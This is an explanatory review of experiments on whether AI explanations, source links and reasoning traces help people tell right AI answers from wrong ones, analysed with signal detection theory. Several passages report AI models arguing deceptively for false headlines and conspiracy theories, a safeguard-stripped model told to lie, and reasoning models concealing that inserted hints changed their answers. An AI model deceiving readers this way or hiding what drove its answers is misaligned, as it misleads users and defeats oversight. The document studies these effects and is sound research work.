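# Whether AI-generated explanations help or mislead people who check AI answers

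## What it means to check an AI answer, and how to measure whether help works

Large language models, the software behind assistants such as ChatGPT, answer questions in fluent prose, and some of the answers are wrong. The person asking has to decide whether to accept each answer. Most assistants provide material that can inform this decision, such as a reason, a worked solution or a few links. Some experimental systems add an argument against the answer. For several years, researchers have run experiments to find out whether such material helps people tell right answers from wrong ones or only makes them more likely to accept answers.

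In this research, an explanation is usually any text that supports an answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for supporting details about why an answer is correct, and leaves open whether those details describe how the model reached it.

The person who must decide, the checker, is often an ordinary user with a question about health or law and no quick way to look up the answer. Other checkers work for the companies that build the models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard stage of training, people compare or rate a model's outputs, and the developer adjusts the model towards the outputs they preferred. A rater who falls for a well-written wrong answer, unlike a user who does, also teaches the next model to write that way. Kim and colleagues suspect that people's preference for long answers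 already explains why chat assistants give so much supporting detail without being asked.

Legislation now commonly requires people to oversee AI in high-risk settings. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats this oversight as a detection problem. Some outputs are inaccurate or unfair, and the overseer has to spot them among the rest.

### Four outcomes and three rates

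An answer is right or wrong, and the checker accepts or rejects it. That leaves four possible outcomes, two of them mistakes.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | correct acceptance | underreliance |
| **Answer is wrong** | overreliance | correct rejection |

Three rates describe how often each outcome occurs. H is the share of right answers that the checker accepts. F is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. The base rate, p, is the share of the AI's answers that are right to begin with, and it depends on the AI and the questions. The checker's accuracy, meaning the share of answers that the checker classifies correctly, follows from these:

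accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)

The first term is the right answers that the checker accepts, and the second is the wrong answers that the checker rejects.

Two checkers can be equally accurate even if one accepts nearly every answer and the other is much more selective. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for how people distinguish signal from noise, separates a checker's tendency to accept answers from their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It assumes that each answer gives the checker some impression of how right it looks. Right answers look better on average, but some wrong answers look better than some right ones. The checker sets a cutoff and accepts any answer that looks better than that.

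Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average impression that right answers make and the average impression that wrong answers make, in standard deviations. The usual version of the theory assumes that both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and then the two acceptance rates are enough to work it out:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so z of 50% is 0, z of 84% is about 1 and z of 16% is about −1. A checker who accepts 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 2. If H equals F, d′ is 0 and the checker's verdict carries no information about whether an answer is right, whether the checker accepts 10% of all answers or 90%.

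Acceptance bias is the position of the cutoff:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

When c is zero, the cutoff is midway between the two groups. A negative c means the checker leans towards accepting answers, and a positive c towards rejecting them. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses these two formulas to describe how people take AI advice in general. An explanation can move the two groups of impressions further apart, which helps the checker tell right answers from wrong ones, or it can lower the cutoff, which only makes the checker accept more answers.

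An experiment on exam problems shows why it is worth calculating both how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems, each with an AI's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answer, a second also saw the model's reasoning trace (the intermediate text a model writes before it answers), and a third saw the answer with arguments for and against it. The second and third groups both judged 60.4% of answers correctly, but the group with the trace accepted more of the right answers (75.0% compared with 67.7%) and more of the wrong ones (54.0% compared with 46.9%).

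Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the trace mostly persuaded people. Their acceptance rates don't quite support this. By the formulas above, d′ is 0.57 with the trace and 0.54 with the two-sided arguments, against 0.16 for the bare answer (where people accepted 60.4% of right answers and 54.2% of wrong ones). The two kinds of help differ mainly in the cutoff. With the trace, c is −0.39. With the two-sided arguments it is −0.19, almost the same as for the bare answer. All of these differences are uncertain, because each group had only 25 people judging eight answers each, so each acceptance rate is based on about a hundred judgements and has a standard error of about five percentage points.

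### When more acceptance pays off

Explanations often raise H and F together. Call the two rises dH and dF. Accuracy then changes by

p × dH − (1 − p) × dF

since the rise in H earns something on every right answer and the rise in F loses something on every wrong one. The change is positive when p × dH is larger than (1 − p) × dF. Solving for p gives the break-even point:

p > dF / (dH + dF)

If an explanation raises H and F by the same amount, it improves accuracy whenever the AI is right more than half the time. If it raises H and leaves F unchanged, it improves accuracy at any base rate. Material that lowers both rates, such as a blunt warning that the AI makes mistakes, improves accuracy only when the base rate is below the threshold.

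In an invented example, a checker who sees only the answers accepts 70% of right ones and 40% of wrong ones. With fluent explanations, the same checker accepts 85% and 60%. Discrimination is 0.78 in both cases, so the explanations lowered the checker's cutoff for accepting an answer without helping the checker tell right answers from wrong ones. Acceptance rises by 15 points for right answers and 20 points for wrong ones, so the break-even base rate is 20/35, or 57%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers from a strong AI that is right 90% of the time and 1,000 from a weak one that is right 40% of the time.

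| Invented example, 1,000 answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI, bare answer | 630 | 60 | 690 |
| Strong AI, with explanation | 765 | 40 | 805 |
| Weak AI, bare answer | 280 | 360 | 640 |
| Weak AI, with explanation | 340 | 240 | 580 |

The explanation adds 11.5 points of accuracy with the strong AI and removes 6 with the weak one.

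The gain with the strong AI is somewhat suspect, though. A checker who accepted all 1,000 of its answers unread would get 900 verdicts right, which beats 805. When the AI is this good and all mistakes count equally, anything that pushes the checker towards accepting answers unchecked will raise accuracy. Meanwhile, the number of wrong answers accepted rises from 40 to 60.

Berger and colleagues find the same dependence in their model of advice-taking. Leaning towards accepting the AI's advice improves the final decision when the AI is more accurate than the person, and tends to hurt when the person is more accurate. In one of their datasets, which asks people to spot fake hotel reviews, unaided people got 51% right, about chance, and the AI got 87%. People would have done better on this task by agreeing with the AI more often, even without gaining any insight.

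So far every mistake has cost the same, which is rarely true. Someone who rejects a correct drug dose looks it up again. Someone who accepts a wrong one takes it. Let accepting a wrong answer cost k times as much as rejecting a right one. The loss from the rise in F then counts k times, and the break-even point becomes

p > k × dF / (dH + k × dF)

With k at 10, the invented explanation helps only if the base rate is above 93%, so it no longer helps with the strong AI. If rejecting one right answer counts as a loss of one unit, the bare answers lose 270 units from rejected right answers and 400 from accepted wrong ones, 670 in all. With the explanation, the total is 135 plus 600, or 735. The best cutoff depends on the gains and losses from each outcome, a standard principle of signal detection theory that *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) applies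 to people working with automated classifiers. For a checker, this means accepting an answer only when the odds that it is right are better than k to 1, which for k of 10 means being about 91% sure.

Real explanations can look better than the invented one. In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding an explanation (with no links to sources) raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. The rises are 11.0 and 4.6 points, so the break-even base rate is only 29%, which any useful assistant exceeds. At ten to one it is 81%. (It looks odd that people agreed with wrong answers more than with right ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, so the wrong answer was often the one people would have guessed anyway.)

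These calculations rest on the fragile assumption that H and F stay fixed as p changes. People who learn that an AI is nearly always right will probably accept more of its answers, both correct and incorrect, with or without an explanation, and then the rises measured at one base rate won't apply exactly at another. The break-even formula is best used to judge whether an effect measured in one experiment could plausibly change sign elsewhere.

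### Trust, satisfaction and the overall score

Trust, reliance and accuracy are easy to confuse. Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is behaviour, which here means accepting the answer. A person can distrust a system and still have to rely on it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance objectively and found no agreement on how to measure it. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance and eight reported underreliance. Eight counted how often people agreed with the AI, which treats accepting a wrong answer the same as accepting a right one. Twenty also collected ratings of trust, confidence, usefulness and similar qualities. Raees and Papangelis argue that these ratings don't show whether people rely on the AI at the right moments.

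In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed each of 800 people one AI judgement about a moral scenario, with a chain of reasoning that often contained a planted error. Each person said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements. Trust rose with agreement (a correlation of 0.82) and fell with error detection (−0.45). The negative correlation is not necessarily a problem, since people who find an error should trust the system less. The effect of tone is a stronger reason not to measure trust alone. When the reasoning used confident phrases such as "without doubt", people found fewer of the errors but their trust ratings did not change, so a study that asked only about trust would have missed the effect.

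Confidence and satisfaction are also poor measures of whether an explanation helps. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, an explanation raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.55 to 5.26 on a seven-point scale when the AI was right, and from 4.92 to 5.47 when it was wrong. Their rating of how well the AI had justified its answer rose to nearly the same level for right answers (from 2.58 to 5.52) and wrong ones (from 2.81 to 5.51). The share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question, a rough sign of dissatisfaction, fell from around 70% to 28% in both cases. Higher helpfulness ratings can even go with worse checking. In the exam-problem study, the explanations that argued only for the AI's answer got the most votes as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached it (83% of responses), but the people who read them accepted wrong answers most often (58%).

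Overall accuracy can hide the harm an explanation does, because gains on right answers can cancel losses on wrong ones. This is a problem even though accuracy doesn't rise just because checkers are pleased. One clear demonstration uses AI models as the checkers, a role they increasingly take in training and evaluation. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge answers to questions about images, first without an explanation and then with a plausible one that supported the answer. Average accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7% depending on the kind of explanation, but the rate of rejecting wrong answers fell by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points. One model, Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate overall while rejecting fewer wrong answers. On average, the judges became more willing to accept answers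 (c fell by about 0.4), with no clear change in d′, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The break-even formula explains why accuracy stayed flat. A plain justification raised acceptance of right answers by 10.7 points and of wrong answers by 12.7, so it would improve accuracy only if more than 54% of the answers were right. In the test set, 84 of 180 answers (47%) were right, slightly below that threshold. If 90% had been right, the same increases would have raised accuracy by more than eight points. People may shift by different amounts than AI judges, but the same formula applies.

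Careful studies therefore report results for right and wrong answers separately. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes studies that test only whether a person with the AI does better than the person alone. That is a fair test of a product, but it doesn't show how the explanation affected the result. Readers also have to check the denominator of each paper's measure. "False trust", the headline measure in the exam-problem study, is the share of *accepted* answers that are wrong, so it depends on how often the AI is wrong. People who saw the reasoning trace had a false trust of 41.9% when half the answers were wrong. With the same H and F and an AI that was right 90% of the time, it would have been about 7%.

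### How the experiments work

In a between-subjects experiment, each person sees only one kind of explanation, and the researchers compare groups. In a within-subjects experiment, each person sees all of them, so the experiment needs fewer people to detect an effect of a given size, but participants notice the contrast. Kim and colleagues ran a within-subjects experiment with 308 people, and 28 of them wrote that they had gone against the AI when it offered no explanation. One wrote that "One sentence answers felt incomplete". A bare answer looks suspicious next to seven others, most of them with supporting material, but it might not on its own, so this design could exaggerate the effect of explanations on acceptance.

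Researchers nearly always control how often the AI is wrong, because a good model makes too few mistakes to study. Some pick equal numbers of right and wrong answers from a model's real output, as the exam-problem study did. Others ask a model to argue for a wrong answer, or take sound reasoning and edit an error into it. Researchers who plant errors know exactly what there was to find, but they also need to measure how often people report errors in clean text. In the moral-scenario study, people reported an error in 15.5% of the reasoning chains that had none. When the researchers had left out an important step, people reported an error 39.4% of the time. Some of those reports must also be false alarms, so people noticed the omissions less than 39.4% of the time.

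Most studies ask people for their own answer first, then let them revise it after seeing the AI's advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 did this at least in part. This order lets researchers see who switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one and who abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one. It also changes the task. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets and found that when people's own judgement differed from the AI's, they switched to its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. These people look far more stubborn than those in the exam-problem study, who mostly could not solve the problems and so had no answer of their own to defend.

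In the pooled data, the AI was right less often when the person disagreed with it than it was overall. It was right in 77% of all cases. It disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%, so it was right in only about 62% of disputes. If an explanation mainly affects people who already doubt the answer, 62% is the figure to compare with the break-even point.

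Pay matters because checking takes effort, and a participant on a flat fee loses no money by agreeing with every answer. Kim and colleagues paid everyone a flat $3.75. Palod and colleagues paid a base of $3.00 plus 25 cents for each correct verdict. Under that bonus, a participant loses the same 25 cents for accepting a wrong answer as for rejecting a right one, so the scheme rewards the cutoff that is best when k is 1. Neither study gave participants a reason to be as wary as someone checking a drug dose.

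The participants were lay people recruited online in 20 of the 22 reviewed experiments, and seven of the 22 used a simulated AI. About half of the 22 papers acknowledge that participants had little stake or expertise in the task. Studies of experts are needed to learn how far the results apply to radiologists or professional programmers, and there are fewer of those.

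## Explanations that argue for the answer given

A chat assistant normally follows its answer to a factual question with a paragraph of reasons for that answer, even when the answer is wrong. Most people encounter this one-sided kind of explanation, and in most experiments it makes checkers accept more answers. It can help a checker tell right answers from wrong ones only if the reasons for a wrong answer look worse than the reasons for a right one, and often the difference is slight.

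### How the text acts on a checker

A checker who knows little about lungs can't directly judge a paragraph about how much water they contain. They can see how long the paragraph is, how smoothly it reads and whether it contains specific figures. In people, these features are a fair sign of competence, because someone who writes clearly about lungs has usually studied them. A language model writes fluently about everything, so the features are a much weaker sign of its competence, but readers still rely on them. Kim and colleagues, drawing on research in psychology, note that people find explanations compelling even when they contain little content, and that superficial cues matter more when people lack time and knowledge. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, cite a 1978 experiment in which people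 were more willing to comply with a request that came with a reason, even a trivial or nonsensical one.

The content matters too. Before reading, the checker may have had a vague hunch and one or two half-remembered facts. Afterwards the checker has several new considerations in favour of the AI's answer and none against it. How much should that change the checker's mind? Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

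odds after reading = odds before reading × P(text | answer right) / P(text | answer wrong)

The fraction compares how likely such an explanation is when the answer is right with how likely it is when the answer is wrong. If the AI can write an equally good explanation either way, the fraction is 1 and the explanation should not change the reader's confidence in the answer. Readers rarely correct for this, probably because they can see the good explanation but would have to imagine an equally good one for the other answer. Right and wrong answers then both seem better to them by a similar amount, which affects their verdicts in the same way as lowering the cutoff for accepting an answer.

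A satisfying explanation also makes people less inclined to check the answer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people wanted to ask far fewer follow-up questions when they had an explanation. They also opened links slightly less often when an explanation came above them (for right answers, 25.0% compared with 28.2%), though this difference could be chance. The explanations ran to as many as 180 words, yet they added only about two seconds to the average time spent on a right answer and ten seconds to the time spent on a wrong one. Reading 90 words takes more than 20 seconds at an ordinary pace, so people must have skimmed the explanations or read them in the time they would otherwise have spent thinking about the question.

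Some readers also mistake an explanation for a record of work the system has done. In a preliminary study, the same researchers watched 16 people use ChatGPT and interviewed them. Nine took its explanations as fairly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers, at least when the explanations had features such as numbered steps or cited sources. Only three firmly rejected the idea, and all three knew a lot about language models. Readers who think the system has already done the work have one more reason not to repeat it themselves.

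### Classifiers that highlighted words

The worry is older than chat assistants. Around 2020, researchers on explainable AI mostly studied classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, and hoped that showing people the basis for a classification would help them catch mistakes. Several studies seemed to confirm this, since people who saw explanations did better than people working alone. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tabulated eight studies, and in every one the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. On one task, guessing people's income bracket, participants alone got 65% right, the AI 75%, and the two together 73%.

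Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations do more than push people towards a stronger AI, using tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the exam questions. The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and a confidence score. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and an argument of at most two sentences for the exam. The researchers condensed the arguments for correct options from a preparation book and wrote matching ones for the incorrect options, so people checking a wrong answer saw a competent argument for it, much as they do with a chat assistant.

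People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score were more accurate than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks. On beer reviews they got 89% right, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people alone. People who also saw highlights supporting the recommended verdict got 88% right. Adding explanations made no significant difference on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and exam questions, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects cancelled out.

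With an AI that is right 84% of the time, right answers outnumber wrong ones by about five to one. By the break-even formula, if an explanation raised acceptance of right answers without changing accuracy, it must have raised acceptance of wrong answers by about five times as many percentage points. This is plausible because people already accepted most of the right answers and had little room to accept more. The estimate is rough because each set of reviews contained only eight wrong recommendations, and a non-significant difference in accuracy could hide a small gain or loss.

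Book reviews were an exception, where highlights for the recommended verdict improved people's accuracy by 5% on the reviews the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that most of these mistakes were obvious to people, who saw after every review whether they had been right and so may have learned to discount the AI. Adding highlights for the opposite verdict when the AI's confidence was low made people agree less with those recommendations but did not make them more accurate.

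Lack of motivation can't easily explain these results. Participants earned money for each correct decision, and the bonus for reviews started above 90% accuracy. The AI was right 84% of the time, so nobody could earn that bonus just by copying it.

### Paragraphs from a chat assistant

Kim and colleagues repeated the test with the kind of text people now see every day. They registered their design and analysis in advance and used eight kinds of response, covering every combination of three features: whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with three clickable links. The responses answered factual questions and supposedly came from an assistant called Theta. To get the explanations, the researchers asked ChatGPT why the right answer was right and, separately, why the wrong answer was right. The links were real ones found by Perplexity, an AI search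 engine. Participants could open the links but were told not to search for anything else, and they got no feedback on how they were doing.

When the AI was wrong and gave no links, 21.8% of participants got the question right without an explanation and 17.2% with one. The table gives the acceptance rates for all four versions of a response. The last four columns are calculated from those rates using the formulas for discrimination, cutoff and accuracy.

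| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Accuracy if AI is right 50% of the time | Accuracy if AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 | 51.5% | 74.2% |

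Discrimination is close to zero in every row because the researchers picked questions on which most people guess wrong. The explanation on its own seems to improve discrimination by 0.17, but that is about one standard error. The cutoff changed more clearly, moving a quarter of a standard deviation towards accepting the answer.

Links, by contrast, raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10, which improves accuracy however often the AI is right. Discrimination rose by 0.48, roughly three standard errors. Adding an explanation to an answer that already had links raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, undoing much of that reduction. It also raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points, so it still improves accuracy if the AI is right more than 57% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting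 a right one, the AI must be right more than 93% of the time for the explanation to help.

Links helped in this study, but all of them were real and relevant, and they mostly gave accurate information. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened one. When people did open a link, they rejected 37.0% of wrong answers, compared with 24.2% when they had links but didn't open any, and they took about twice as long. They still accepted nearly two thirds of the wrong answers. Because these people chose to click, they may also have been more careful or more doubtful to begin with.

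Participants' confidence followed a different pattern from their accuracy. It was highest, at 5.83 on the seven-point scale, when a right answer came with both an explanation and links. When a wrong answer came with both, confidence was 5.61, although only 23.1% of participants got those questions right. Only 12.7% wanted to ask a follow-up question when a right answer came with both, compared with 25.6% when a wrong one did.

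Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, giving figures or facts that refuted the answer. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, 83.3% of those with a consistent one, and about 73% of those with no explanation. A contradiction therefore mainly removed the increase in acceptance that an explanation would otherwise have produced. The contradictions were unplanned and affected only three questions, so part of the difference could come from the questions themselves.

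Asking for more explanation may not protect people, since it rarely changed their answers in the preliminary study. The 16 participants answered three questions with ChatGPT, then went through them again with suggested prompts, such as asking it to explain step by step or to say why it might be wrong. They gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

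### Longer explanations

To separate the effect of length from that of content, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied how much an AI wrote in support of the same answer. Participants, 301 across all the experiments, estimated the probability that each answer was correct. In the length experiments, they saw a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words), or a single sentence of about nine words that gave the answer and how sure the AI was. Participants' confidence rose with each step up in length, although the answers were the same and so no more likely to be correct.

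The researchers measured discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare sentence, which correspond to a d′ of about 0.14 and 0.25 under the usual bell-curve assumptions. There is moderate statistical evidence that the two do not differ, so the extra 50 to 100 words raised confidence without improving discrimination.

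People who read the models' default explanations distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so the explanations left out information that could have separated many right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" did lower people's confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, discrimination improved. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, presumably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't show which other option is right.

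### Arguments for false claims

In the experiments described so far, the AI's mistakes were natural or close imitations of natural ones. Danry and colleagues tested what happens when an AI argues for something false on purpose. They asked 589 people to rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), and to revise the rating after seeing an AI's verdict. Some people saw only a verdict, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early large language model. The researchers had prepared an honest explanation and a deceptive one for each headline.

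A false verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these shifts by another 0.32 and 0.72 points, so the verdict alone accounted for roughly 70% of the total shift. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation.

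Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Deceptive explanations are not necessarily more persuasive, because honest feedback often confirms what a person already thinks, which leaves little room for the rating to move. The researchers also had not planned this comparison in advance. A more useful finding is about logically invalid explanations, which would not have supported the verdict even if every statement in them had been true. For false headlines, these explanations lowered belief by 0.35 points relative to valid ones, about as much as a deceptive explanation had added. Invalidity made no significant difference when the AI was discrediting true headlines.

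*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the truth has an advantage when an AI argues for only one side. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. An automated fact-check rated about 91% of the theories false.

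When a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed argued for a conspiracy theory, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and when it argued against the theory, belief fell by 12.1. With the ordinary GPT-4o, the shifts were 11.9 and 12.9. The rise and fall did not differ significantly in size with either version. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour went from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims. In the experiment with the safeguards removed, participants rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger (4.11 compared with 3.84 out of 5) and more informative than those against, and the arguments for conspiracies also raised their trust in AI more. However, large shifts were more common when the AI argued against the theory, with 16% of people moving at least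 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory.

The break-even calculation can also be applied to these shifts. If an AI argues for the accurate side in a share p of conversations, average belief moves towards the truth when p times the shift from accurate arguments is larger than (1 − p) times the shift from misleading ones. The break-even share is 53% for the unguarded model and 48% for the ordinary one, so arguments from either model help on average only if the model takes the accurate side in about half of conversations or more. How persuasive an argument from these models was gave almost no information about whether its conclusion was true.

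In a third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers changed this by telling the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Clearly false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9% of the checkable claims it made in support of conspiracies. Arguing against conspiracies still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but arguing for them now raised it by only 4.6, which puts the break-even share at 29%. One-sided arguments become informative when the AI can't argue equally well for a falsehood. The instruction protected people only partly, because selective true statements still moved them towards claims that were mostly false.

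The AI in these conversations was instructed to persuade, so a single paragraph from an assistant that is merely mistaken may not have effects of the same size. But an assistant that has made an honest error will usually still write a sincere-sounding case for it, and its reader is in much the same position as the people in those conversations.

### Wrong reasons for right answers

An explanation can also be wrong when the answer is right. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, studied this with 160 people who classified buildings by architectural style. One group had no help, another had the AI's advice alone, a third had advice with correct explanations, and a fourth had correct advice with incorrect explanations. People who read the incorrect explanations did worse both with the AI's help and when they later classified buildings on their own, and they gave poorer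 accounts of how to tell the styles apart.

The fall in performance during the task is a form of underreliance. When the advice is correct, a wrong final answer can only come from rejecting it, so the bad explanations must have led some people to reject correct answers. The later fall is a different harm, which verification accuracy does not capture, because a checker can accept a correct answer and still learn a false reason for it. This matters most in teaching, or in any job where the person must eventually work without the AI. With about 40 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain.

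### Reviewers who had to decide quickly

A field experiment on innovation proposals is closer to ordinary office work. Press coverage presented it as evidence that reviewers defer to an AI's wrong decisions when these come with a narrative. In the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025), 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 early-stage innovations should go forward. They worked without AI, with AI recommendations alone, or with recommendations and a written rationale. According to an earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), the proposals were solutions to a global health equity challenge, the AI was GPT-4, and the evaluators were 72 experts and 156 community screeners.

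When evaluators had to screen proposals quickly, the rationales made them rely more on the AI's recommendations, which Lane and Boussioux say may reduce meaningful oversight. Evaluators agreed most with rationales that were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. Both groups with AI help still screened better than the people working alone. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the finding about wrong decisions concerns only the AI's advice to reject proposals, which evaluators followed disproportionately, "substantially increasing false negatives". These are proposals that evaluators turned down but an independent expert panel would have advanced. Evaluators overrelied on the AI when they followed its advice to reject such proposals.

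This error is particularly harmful in screening, because a weak proposal that gets through will face another review, while a good one that is rejected probably won't. Suppose a rationale raised acceptance of right and wrong rejections equally, and losing a good proposal was five times as bad as advancing a weak one. The AI's rejections would then have to be right more than 83% of the time for the rationales to do more good than harm.

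### When arguing for the answer pays

The best argument for one-sided explanations is that many people reject good answers for bad reasons. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants agreed with the AI in 82% of their responses. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, and the AI's answer would have been right 39% of the time. An explanation that persuaded them to accept the AI's answer in these cases would have raised their overall accuracy by about one percentage point. The gain is small, but the models were weak and got only about half the questions right. With a better AI, each misguided objection would lower people's accuracy more.

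Based on the results from Kim and colleagues, their explanations would also add about nine points of accuracy with an AI that is right 90% of the time. Arguments against conspiracy theories corrected many false beliefs too, sometimes by a large margin. A developer therefore has a reasonable argument for keeping the explanations if the model is accurate and both kinds of mistake do little and roughly equal harm to users. The argument also depends on people being reluctant to accept answers without explanations.

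Saving time is a weaker argument for explanations. People in the experiment by Kim and colleagues spent no less time on answers with explanations, so any saving would have to come from skipped follow-up questions and searches. Skipping a search is a benefit only if the search would have confirmed the answer.

Some technical papers treat user acceptance as a benefit in itself. *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on predicting how much one member of a network trusts another, which is useful for detecting fraud. The paper lists as an advantage that the models show their inference step by step, which "fosters user acceptance". But when enough labelled data was available, the language models were less accurate than the best specialised methods. In that case, users who prefer the tool that gives reasons could end up with more mistakes.

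Small user studies can't settle whether explanations help or mislead. Suppose 20 volunteers each judge ten answers with explanations and ten without, and half of each set is wrong. That gives 100 judgements of wrong answers in each condition, and the difference between the two acceptance rates has a standard error of about six percentage points. The 4.6-point rise in overreliance that Kim and colleagues found with 308 people is smaller than that, and even the 11-point gain on right answers would be hard to establish. Such a study could show that volunteers like the explanations or work much faster with them, but it would be most likely to miss the increase in accepted wrong answers, the effect a developer most needs to know about.

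## Reasoning traces and their summaries

A one-sided explanation usually comes after the answer and argues for it. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 instead write a long reasoning trace before the answer. The trace therefore looks to readers like a record of how the model reached its answer, which an explanation written afterwards can't be.

One problem in the study by Palod and colleagues is to evaluate an integral. R1's trace contains a symmetry rule, a doubt about whether the rule always holds, a fresh derivation of it, the integration itself and a comparison with the four options. It ends with notes about the required output format, which participants also had to read. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, condensed all this into a few sentences. The summary names the method but replaces the working with the phrase "After performing the necessary calculations, we find", followed by the result.

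Users of commercial assistants mostly see only the summary. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all seem to show a summary instead of the trace, according to Palod and colleagues. One obvious reason is that traces are long. Another likely reason is commercial, since published traces give competitors good training material. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models on R1's traces, on summaries of them, on explanations written afterwards, and on traces that an algorithm had built to be correct. Training on R1's own traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models.

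### Faithfulness and plausibility

A reasoning trace is faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer, and plausible if it looks sound to the reader. A trace can have one property without the other because training mostly rewards right final answers, which reinforces whatever text tends to precede them, whether or not that text describes the computation. A model that summarises a trace has only the text to work from, so it can't add information about the computation, but it can leave out the hesitations and make the result more plausible.

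*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested whether traces influence answers and whether models disclose that influence. Hints inserted into the traces of three reasoning models reliably changed their answers across 45,000 samples. When asked to explain the changed answers, the models did not mention the inserted text in over 90% of the cases with the most extreme hints. Traces can be unfaithful too. The paper cites earlier experiments in which the trace never mentioned something that had biased the answer, and others in which a model corrected its own errors without acknowledging it in the trace.

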